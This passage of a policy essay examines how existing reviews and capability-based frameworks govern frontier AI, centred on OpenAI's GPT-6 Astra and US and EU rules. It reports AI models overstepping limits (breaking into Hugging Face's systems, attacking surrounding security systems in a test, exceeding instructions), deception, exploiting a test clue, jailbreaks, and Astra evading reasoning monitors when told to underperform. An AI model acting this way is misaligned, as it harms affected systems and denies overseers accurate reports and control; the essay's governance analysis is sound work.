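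Timing is also a problem, because the panel reads a proposal before the work begins. A panel that reviewed the plan for Mythos Preview could not have known how well the model would write exploits, and would have needed to review the project again once there were test results. Ordinary ethics boards already do something similar, since they must approve changes to a study and review riskier studies at least once a year.

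### Would more review slow harmless work?

Many scientists would object to sending capability research to ethics boards. Boards usually know about consent forms and medical risks, and few members could judge whether an exploit is new or a virus design would work. Boards also have a reputation for delaying work that threatens nobody. Michigan hospitals had been saving lives with a simple checklist to prevent bloodstream infections, but in 2007 federal regulators objected that the Johns Hopkins University researchers studying it had not gone through the right review. The researchers stopped collecting data until the regulators relented early the next year.

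Delay can be dangerous in AI research too. A developer that must wait months to test a model for hacking ability may release it with less testing, or release it late to the defenders who need it. Developers also run too many tests for a committee to consider each one. Anthropic, for example, reviewed 141,006 runs.

Boards can partly solve their lack of expertise. HHS's text lets them invite specialists, who cannot vote, and the Stanford panel shows that a university can set up a separate group for another kind of risk. Finding enough independent specialists will be harder, because AI companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models. The Common Rule bars board members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest, except to provide information. A company's staff could therefore explain a test to such a board but should not decide whether it goes ahead.

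How much review delays research depends on what triggers it. Requiring approval for every experiment with a language model would cause the delays critics predict. A narrower trigger might cover tests that turn off a powerful model's safeguards and connect it to the internet, or studies that try to influence people who don't know they are involved. A board could approve the set-up once instead of reviewing thousands of similar runs. The Common Rule already works somewhat like this, with exemptions for low-risk studies and a faster procedure in which one experienced reviewer can approve a study but only a full board can reject it.

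Giving boards a say over how people later use research findings would be harder. A board can ask concrete questions about a test that might send false information to the police, because the test itself would cause the harm. To judge whether a published finding would help attackers more than defenders, the board would have to answer a question on which Carlini and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues reach different conclusions, and it would know less than either group.

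## Do the gaps have a common cause?

One explanation seems to cover all four gaps: the usual triggers for the older reviews don't depend on what a model can do.

This explanation is accurate as a description, but export law is a counterexample. The control on model weights used training compute, a stand-in for ability, as its trigger, yet BIS never enforced it. The explanation also combines several claims about models that don't apply equally to every review.

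### Five ways a model can fail to fit

Models differ in at least five ways from what the older reviews usually handle. How much each difference contributes to a gap is a matter of judgement.

| Hypothesis | Secure development lifecycle | Export law | Product safety law | Research ethics boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No specification: nobody lists the ability before training | Main cause | Contributes | Little effect | Little effect |
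| No fixed object: people can use the ability without receiving the weights, and the same weights can do more in a different set-up | Contributes | Main cause | Contributes | Little effect |
| No single purpose: the model serves many uses | Contributes | Contributes | Main cause | Little effect |
| No identifiable recipient: the provider may not know who its users are, or who has copied published weights | Little effect | Contributes | Contributes | Little effect |
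| Third-party choice: harm depends on what someone else does with the ability | Contributes | Little effect | Contributes | Main cause |

The gaps have different main causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A complete list of a model's abilities would let software reviewers test for exploit-writing, but a medical device regulator would still have to show that the maker intended a medical use. Third-party choice poses little difficulty for export law, which exists largely because buyers may misuse what they buy.

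None of the five hypotheses explains why the Common Rule leaves out most privately funded research. That part of the gap isn't specific to AI, since a company that pays for its own psychology experiment can usually skip ethics board review too.

Restricting who receives a model becomes less effective over time. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A licence that keeps a closed model from a company may therefore lose much of its effect within a year.

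### How a capability changes after a review

A model's weights stay the same until someone retrains it, but what people can do with the model also depends on what they ask it to do, the tools they use with it and how much computing power they use for each task.

The evidence is best for computing power. Models work through a task by processing tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers normally limit how many a model may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect of raising that limit. AISI estimated the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. AISI also tested models on a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. None could complete it with fewer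 than 30 million tokens, so a reviewer who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure.

The extra computing can be cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. An attempt at the higher limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% from a tenfold increase in tokens, which requires no particular technical skill from the operator.

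More computing improves scores on some tests much more than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the computing limits on seven benchmarks. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, although the test used only 12 of them. The gain was similar on Humanity's Last Exam, which asks expert questions from many fields. Scores barely changed on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, or on HealthBench, a medical one. But all ten models that took AISI's short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

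AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. If so, a model's hacking ability is more likely than its medical advice to improve after a review. But extra computing doesn't always help with hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that an unnamed model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, yet a much larger token limit hardly helped it.

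Prompting a model to try again can also raise its score. McFadyen and colleagues let models answer the same question repeatedly, prompting them to refine the last answer or try something different. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised scores by 9.3 points over first answers alone, and by 25.2 points if the models were told whether each answer was right. The researchers counted a question as solved if any answer was correct, so a user who can't recognise the right answer would gain less, but someone testing an exploit can often see whether it works.

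The evidence on how much tools matter is mixed. A scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that the choice of scaffold alone changed a Claude Opus model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points on a test for AI assistants. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice among three scaffolds explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether models solved programming tasks, though one model used twice as many tokens per solved task with one scaffold as with another. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that none of three alternatives to a simple scaffold raised the success rate of any of the four coding models tested.

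Scaffolds made a larger difference to some older models. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, solved 33.6% to 53.6% of a set of programming tasks, depending on its scaffold. The range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 was only 73.2% to 77.6%. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that newer models learn in post-training to do things that scaffolds once did, such as recovering from a failed step. This may not hold generally, because Starace found that the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on harder questions.

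A newer model can also improve an older one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a stronger model built scaffolds for a weaker one, which then did better on tests of reasoning about people's beliefs and goals without any change to its weights. If the same method works for hacking, the release of a new model could make an old one more dangerous long after its review.

Fine-tuning changes the weights. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it tested what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning improved the models' performance, especially in biology, but that on average they still performed below OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that a review of open weights should test the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify them. Such a review can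 anticipate some later changes, but it can't test training methods that don't exist yet.

A model that seems to have lost an ability may also recover it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 paper's finding that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without removing them. A little further training can then restore a hidden ability.

These results explain why a single approval can't establish what a model will be able to do, but not why the older reviews miss abilities a model already has at release.

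### Missing, uncertain and unenforced rules

Legal scholars have studied similar problems with earlier technologies. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) argues that technology creates legal problems when it makes new kinds of conduct possible. A new activity may need its own law, or it may be unclear how existing law applies to it. An existing rule may also cover too much or too little, or the reason for it may have disappeared.

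Better drafting can't prevent all of these problems. A lawmaker who bans vehicles from a park can decide beforehand whether roller skates count, but can't settle cases that nobody has imagined. In vitro fertilisation, for instance, allowed one woman to provide the egg and another to give birth. A rule giving custody to a child's "mother" then became ambiguous, although its wording had not changed. BIS's 2009 opinion on rented computing became similarly unclear once providers began offering hosted models.

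*Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) separates the question of whether a rule applies from the questions of whether it achieves its purpose and who should decide. This helps distinguish several situations that people call a gap.

In some cases no rule applies. Crootof and Ard give the example of 3D-printed guns. Few people used to make guns at home, so US federal gun law mainly regulates sales and transfers. It doesn't cover someone who prints a gun for personal use. Similarly, the Common Rule doesn't cover privately funded capability research.

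In other cases a rule may apply, but its meaning is uncertain. For example, it is unclear whether hosted access counts as an export, and an agency could clarify its position without new legislation.

A rule can also apply clearly and go unenforced, as the control on model weights did. Crootof and Ard discuss underenforcement that arises when violations become harder to detect or when officials think a rule has become unfair. A change of policy explains this case better than either of those, because Commerce gave up enforcement before companies had to comply.

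The instruction to ethics boards to ignore long-range effects is different again, because it is clear and its authors intended the result.

Whether a problem is called a gap or an overlap can affect the remedy. Crootof and Ard give the example of a houseboat in a world with separate rules for houses and boats. Saying that neither set of rules fits supports writing new law, while saying that both apply supports clarifying the existing rules. A chatbot that gives advice about depression raises the same choice, since it resembles both a publication and a medical device.

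An older count of regulatory gaps found that legal uncertainty was more common than missing law. In Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez sorted 50 US gaps using an adapted version of Bennett Moses's categories. He classed 42% as uncertainty, 26% as rules that covered too much or too little, 20% as obsolete rules and 12% as new problems. He concluded that adapting existing policies would usually be enough. The count is now mainly of historical interest because the papers he reviewed date from early 2018 or before. His examples include X-ray analysis and self-driving cars, which have much clearer purposes than a general chatbot.

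### Authority, knowledge and political will

Perhaps the existing rules were adequate and institutions failed to use them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that general common-law principles are the most powerful tools for governing new technology, and that special legislation tends to protect established companies. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that favours light regulation, says that technology-neutral laws already address most AI-related harms. The 2025 ruling in Megan Garcia's lawsuit gives these arguments some support. But courts usually act after someone has been injured, and a law that handles most harms may still miss the rare attack that does the most damage.

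Agencies also differ in how far they push their powers. The FDA has left general chatbots alone, although it can look beyond a maker's disclaimer. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 under an export rule that fit the model poorly, so a poor fit doesn't always stop an agency from acting.

Some officials may have the authority but lack the knowledge to use it well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on how badly a system could behave. Developers also often control key information, according to *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, CADE's summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues.

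Crootof and Ard describe a similar problem with nineteenth-century railways. The US Congress wanted to regulate shipping rates but lacked the economic expertise and the means to monitor companies, so in 1887 it created a commission to do the work. Crootof and Ard's paper doesn't settle which institution is best suited to handle a new technology, a limitation that a review in Jotwell also notes. There is less evidence that agencies lack the staff to review AI models, although NIST has said that its planned guidance for AI developers depends on available resources.

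These explanations call for different remedies, so it is useful to keep them separate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides problems into a lack of scientific consensus, a poor fit with established frameworks, and failure to use methods experts already agree on. Rewriting a rule doesn't produce a missing test, and when an agency has decided not to act, improving the test doesn't help.

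Politics can also keep a gap open. Fischer (2026), a legal scholar at Drexel University, writes that the United States is intentionally restricting new AI laws. Crootof and Ard's analysis suggests why such a policy can last. If the law permits a technology until someone shows that it is harmful, the people it harms have to make the case for regulation. The future victims of an AI-written exploit don't yet know they will be harmed, while AI developers are few and know what new rules would cost them.

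### Observations that would separate the explanations

The best evidence would come from similar cases that differ in only one important respect. The FDA offers one such comparison, because it has worked out detailed ideas for testing therapy apps but not general chatbots. A mismatch over purpose explains this better than a general shortage of expertise does, but political caution could also explain it.

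A court case could help show whether the obstacle is the rule or a lack of will. If the FDA showed that a chatbot's maker knew of widespread medical use and the court still held that the product was not a device, the obstacle would be the rule. If the agency had the same evidence and never brought a case, a lack of will would be more likely.

The EU has been much more willing than the United States to pass AI legislation, yet its medical device rules also normally exclude general-purpose chatbots. A lack of political will therefore probably doesn't fully explain the product safety gap.

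If missing knowledge is the main problem, reviewers who receive reliable test results should begin to act on them under their existing rules. Software companies are a good place to test this, because a developer controls its own releases and has full access to its model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview after measuring its ability to exploit vulnerabilities. If another developer had similar results and kept them out of its release review, habit or commercial pressure would be a better explanation, since the developer would have both the knowledge and the authority to act.

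Political pressure should lead officials to treat similar models differently. The June order singled out Anthropic, but this is weak evidence by itself because Amazon's researchers had reported a way past Anthropic's safeguards, not another company's. The evidence would be much stronger if officials received a comparable report about a rival's model and did nothing.

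## What do reviews built around capability catch and miss?

Capability-based reviews, such as those in AI companies' frontier safety frameworks, start from what a model can do. Governments have since adopted parts of this approach. Such a review can catch an ability like Mythos Preview's before release if someone has listed the ability and tests for it well.

### From a named ability to a release decision

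The developer first names an ability that could lead to severe harm. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which a model needs extra protection. Testers try to find out whether a new model has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, limits who can use the model, or withholds it.

Testers usually reduce a model's safeguards first, because a refusal reveals little about what the model could do for an attacker who got past it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, shows how much safeguards can change the results. With its standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove a flaw was real. It completed 92% with Daybreak Blue, a less restricted form of access for approved defenders.

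OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up its own development. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in an area needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

A model can reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in two ways. It can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them. (A hardened system has extra defences against attack.) Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

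### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Without waiting for proof that the model had crossed that threshold, the company paused internal work on Astra that lacked new security controls and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

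The company was also dealing with an incident in which its models, during a hacking test, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both events as reasons for a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results.

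Further tests compared Astra with OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The outside testing company Irregular ran the last two in this table.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software similar to parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
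| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long attack at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected this score was too high because the model had read about some of the flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that one. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test with 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

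OpenAI's security experts then set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours the model had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Within 12 hours it also found a way to turn an ordinary account on the operating system into one with full control.

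These results don't settle whether Astra met the threshold as written. The threshold gives no number for "many" systems, and OpenAI's experts describe two. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a serious attack on a widely used database, but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company eager to avoid the stricter rules could have argued that the model was still at the High level, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that it was Critical.

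In biology, Astra stayed below the Critical threshold on all four main tests. One test measured skill at predicting viral shells, and Anthropic had tested much the same skill in Mythos 5. Older biological reviews would probably have missed it, so testing for capability has a real advantage here. But the thresholds are rough. OpenAI set three of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that choosing them was difficult.

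OpenAI then had to judge the safeguards. On its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

An internal safety group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders approved the release. A limited set of organisations got access on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to approved testers and defenders.

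OpenAI was releasing the model to the public four weeks after first suspecting that it was at the most dangerous level in its framework. The framework allows this if the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI decides whether they are. OpenAI keeps its full report on the safeguards private because details could help attackers, so outsiders can check the test scores more easily than the final judgement.

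### The public versions

Governments have turned parts of this process into law or official policy.

| Scheme | Which models it covers | What the developer does | Can the government stop a release under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Tests the model, reduces risks, secures it and reports serious incidents | Yes, the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
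| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publishes safety information and reports serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same, from 1 January 2027 | No |
| CAISI testing | Models whose developers have signed agreements | Gives government testers access | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models above a classified level of hacking ability | May give the government access for up to 30 days | No |

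Under its AI Act, the EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign it must define levels of risk before they test, say which levels they will accept, and send the Commission a report on each new model. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

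In California, companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that includes their capability thresholds. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law makes these commitments enforceable but lets each company decide how strict they are.

SB 53 covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks, its definition refers to a model acting without meaningful human oversight. The definition may therefore exclude attacks that a person directs using an exploit from a model, although that is the main danger Anthropic saw in Mythos Preview.

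New York's legislature originally passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Congress could override both laws. Pillsbury reported in June that a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily override some state AI laws.

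CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, relies on agreements with developers, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that are still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards, and testers can work in classified settings. This gives CAISI access to information that few outside evaluators have, but it can't order a company to act on what it finds.

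### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House had postponed an earlier ceremony over worries about American competitiveness, and the final order cut the proposed government review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

The executive order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build classified tests of hacking ability. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the agencies also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The government can then ask the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model's first release to "trusted partners", the organisations that get it early.

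Developers can decline review under the executive order. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause stating that the order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the Fable 5 suspension, ten days after the order, gave developers a reason to cooperate. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

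The administration finalised the details in August, but CBS News (2026) reported in September that it had not published them. They were still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked which models they covered and whether they prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Releases delayed and cancelled

Capability reviews have changed what companies do. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, encrypted copies of the model and isolated its test systems. On 28 August, after the new security requirements were in place, it restarted a large training run it had paused. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work.

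The safety committee of OpenAI's board has also twice formally requested a delay to a model, according to testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter, in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, treats this as limited evidence that the committee is doing its job.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised task and on telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it went beyond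 its instructions without checking back.

Those reasons concern how the model behaves, and Jain did not say that it had crossed another capability threshold. A review that measured only hacking skill could have treated GPT-6.1 Astra much like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. But the two kinds of test are connected, because a model that can break into hardened systems does more damage if it ignores its limits. For that reason, OpenAI's plan for Critical models covers unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by people.

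The cancellation also shows why each version needs its own review. In August and September, OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its best-behaved model yet. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems when a task was too hard, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. But within weeks of those descriptions, Astra's successor failed to meet OpenAI's standards.

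Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, under which it can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Evaluators with this access can see problems well before a release, unlike outside testers who get a few weeks with a finished model. The companies still choose the evaluators and decide what they may examine.

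### Abilities and harms outside the tests

A capability review can only compare a model with thresholds that have already been written. OpenAI had a cyber threshold ready for Astra because it had listed cybersecurity as a danger in 2023. It also tracked persuasion until April 2025, when it removed the category from its framework, and it now handles persuasion under other policies. A model as persuasive as those in the University of Zurich's Reddit experiment would therefore cross no threshold in the framework.

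Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking, so its review would miss a model that could help design a dangerous biological virus unless the model was also good at hacking. The EU Code is broader. Companies that sign it must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and they must also look for other systemic risks. That last requirement makes a review more likely to consider an unexpected ability, though someone still has to think of it.

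Capability thresholds are poorly suited to ordinary harms to individual users. OpenAI tests how Astra responds to people who hint at self-harm, and reports improvements. But a fairly weak model can also give bad answers to vulnerable people, so there is no level of capability at which a chatbot first becomes risky for a depressed user.

Reviewers often learn what to test from accidents. OpenAI wrote its test of attacks on surrounding systems after the Hugging Face break-in, using the hardest tasks from the evaluation that its models had been running. The test is useful for later models, but it came too late to help Hugging Face.

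### Weak tests and hidden ability

Even when a review lists an ability to test for, getting a model to show it can take a lot of work. If OpenAI's experts had stopped after a day, they would have recorded no working attack on the browser. Astra also ran at OpenAI's highest effort setting, with up to 64 copies of itself to help. A smaller testing body might not be able to pay for that, and a model could perform better after its review with later tools or more computing power.

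Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because some early versions of the model had found a clue in the test's software. The testers had not told the model that each question had exactly one right answer, but a label in the software included "single_true".

A more worrying possibility is that a model underperforms on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to do badly on tests without getting caught, it could evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning. Monitoring would therefore be a poor way to prove that a future model hadn't hidden its abilities. The result isn't evidence that Astra hid its abilities in the real tests, because here the researchers had told it to.

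### Internal models and open weights

Many reviews begin when a developer prepares a release, but a model can do damage before then. According to Fortune (2026), an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI has since deactivated it. The 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 would not have helped, because it comes just before a release and this model never reached that stage.

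California's law is better on this point because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with that law and the EU Code. The framework applies mainly to released models, and to internal models "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. OpenAI's own rules for Critical models are broader, since they require security and monitoring during development.

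A developer can test an open-weight model before publication just as it would test a hosted one, but users could afterwards remove or bypass most of the safeguards that justified Astra's release. If an open model crossed a threshold as high as Astra's, the developer's main choice would be whether to publish it at all.

One developer's decision to hold back also doesn't bind the others. Open-weight models have been catching up in hacking ability within months, so a review can give defenders some time to repair their systems but can't keep that ability out of circulation for long.

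### Should the tests and thresholds be secret?

The White House showed its AI framework only to the companies taking part. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that other companies, researchers and allied governments did not know how it would work. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy helps the large companies that have read the rules, since open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published.

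There is a good argument for classifying the test questions. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, as OpenAI suspected happened with ExploitBench. Attackers could also learn from detailed tests which weaknesses the government worries about most.

This argument applies to only part of the framework. Without revealing any test questions, the government could say which developers it expects to take part, how they can challenge a decision and how it chooses trusted partners. Publishing a threshold would be harder, because a precise description might give away some of the tests.

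The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. As a compromise, it proposes that government-funded research centres with security clearances could check the tests, while NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would take time and money, but these centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for funding.

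### Does a voluntary review work?

Critics of voluntary review can cite Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which describes OpenAI pausing some of its work in August 2026, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough to continue. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, but a company that pauses alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

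Standards also vary widely between companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, and its grades cover much more than capability testing. Still, a framework can't catch much at a company that makes little effort to apply it.

Supporters of the voluntary approach reply that it is already producing results without slowing American companies. OpenAI delayed one model and cancelled another, and CAISI has tested dozens of models. Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the June order, though formally voluntary, sets up classified benchmarks and a government-run review before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that this could become the basis for stronger federal oversight.

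Flexibility is another argument in their favour. OpenAI retired both tests it had used to identify High-level hacking ability because newer models had become too good at them. If a statute had named those tests, developers would have had to keep running them after they stopped being informative.

However, a law can require a review without specifying the tests. The EU's AI Act requires developers to use up-to-date methods and leaves the details to a code that is easier to revise. OpenAI now favours legal requirements and has said it wants to work with Congress on "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation". That would serve its commercial interest by putting its competitors under the same rules, but it would also remove much of the competitive disadvantage a company faces when it stops to test.

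## When is it better to extend an old process than to build a new one?

Governments had to choose between extending old processes and building new ones long before general-purpose models existed. Since the 1990s, the United States has extended existing reviews to cover encryption software, medical software that changes after approval, the models that banks use, and orders for synthetic DNA. These cases show the benefits and drawbacks of extending a review.

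### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were armies, diplomats and spies, and the State Department controlled its export as a weapon. By the mid-1990s web browsers needed encryption to protect credit card numbers, but it was still on the munitions list.

American companies could easily export only weak encryption, usually with 40-bit keys. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles that number, so trying every 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long. Netscape offered a browser with strong encryption in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 a researcher in France broke the 40-bit encryption in eight days.

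In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list. His order justified controlling the software because of what it could do rather than the information in it, which comes close to a capability trigger. But the move alone changed little for exporters, who waited more than three years for a practical way to sell strong encryption abroad.

| Date | What exporters could do |
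|---|---|
| December 1996 | Sell 56-bit products for up to two years, if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys |
| December 1998 | Sell 56-bit products after a technical review, without key recovery |
| January 2000 | Sell retail products of any strength to most countries after a technical review, and publish source code after notifying the government |
| June 2010 | Classify many products themselves and report once a year |
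| March 2021 | Publish most encryption source code without notifying anyone |

Officials could base the early rules on key length because a company knows that number from its own design. Exporters could also go to court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, sued over the licence he needed to publish an encryption program, and in 1996 a federal judge held that source code is speech. An appeals panel ruled for him in 1999. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules soon afterwards.

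The weak keys caused security problems long after the rules changed because developers left support for them in their software. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers and many websites into using the old export-grade encryption.

The extension made exporting much easier, mostly because the government gave up control over ordinary products. Strong encryption was already available from foreign companies and on the internet, so the controls had restricted American sellers more than foreign buyers. Encryption is therefore a good precedent for adding lighter review routes to an old process, but not for using an old process to contain a dangerous ability.

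### Medical software that changes after approval

US medical device law developed around products that stay much the same after the FDA authorises them. A manufacturer generally has to file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This works for a hip implant, but a company that retrains its software every few months could spend most of its time waiting for reviews.

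In December 2022 Congress added another route to the law, the predetermined change control plan. When it first applies, the maker describes the changes it expects to make to the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes later without a new submission. In its December 2024 guidance for AI devices, the FDA recommends that a plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

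Suppose a hospital uses software that warns nurses when a patient is about to deteriorate, and the software raises too many false alarms. The maker's plan could say that it will retrain the software on data from more patients and test it on data not used in training. The FDA would have agreed to that test before anyone knew the result, and the maker could release the new version only if false alarms fell and the software caught at least as many real emergencies as before.

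The plan moves work to the start of the process, so the maker may pay to justify changes it never makes. The FDA also wants a limited number of specific changes, so a maker with a new idea still has to file again. Little public evidence exists yet on how devices perform after updates under these plans, so the benefit to patients is hard to judge.

A plan can cover only changes that the maker can describe, and those changes generally have to stay within the device's intended use. If the maker of a depression app switched to a newer underlying model, it could test the skills listed in its plan, but the new model might have abilities the plan didn't list. Agreeing on tests beforehand is still useful for general-purpose models. A developer and a reviewer could decide which results would let a new version go ahead and which would require a full review.

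### Bank models and generative AI

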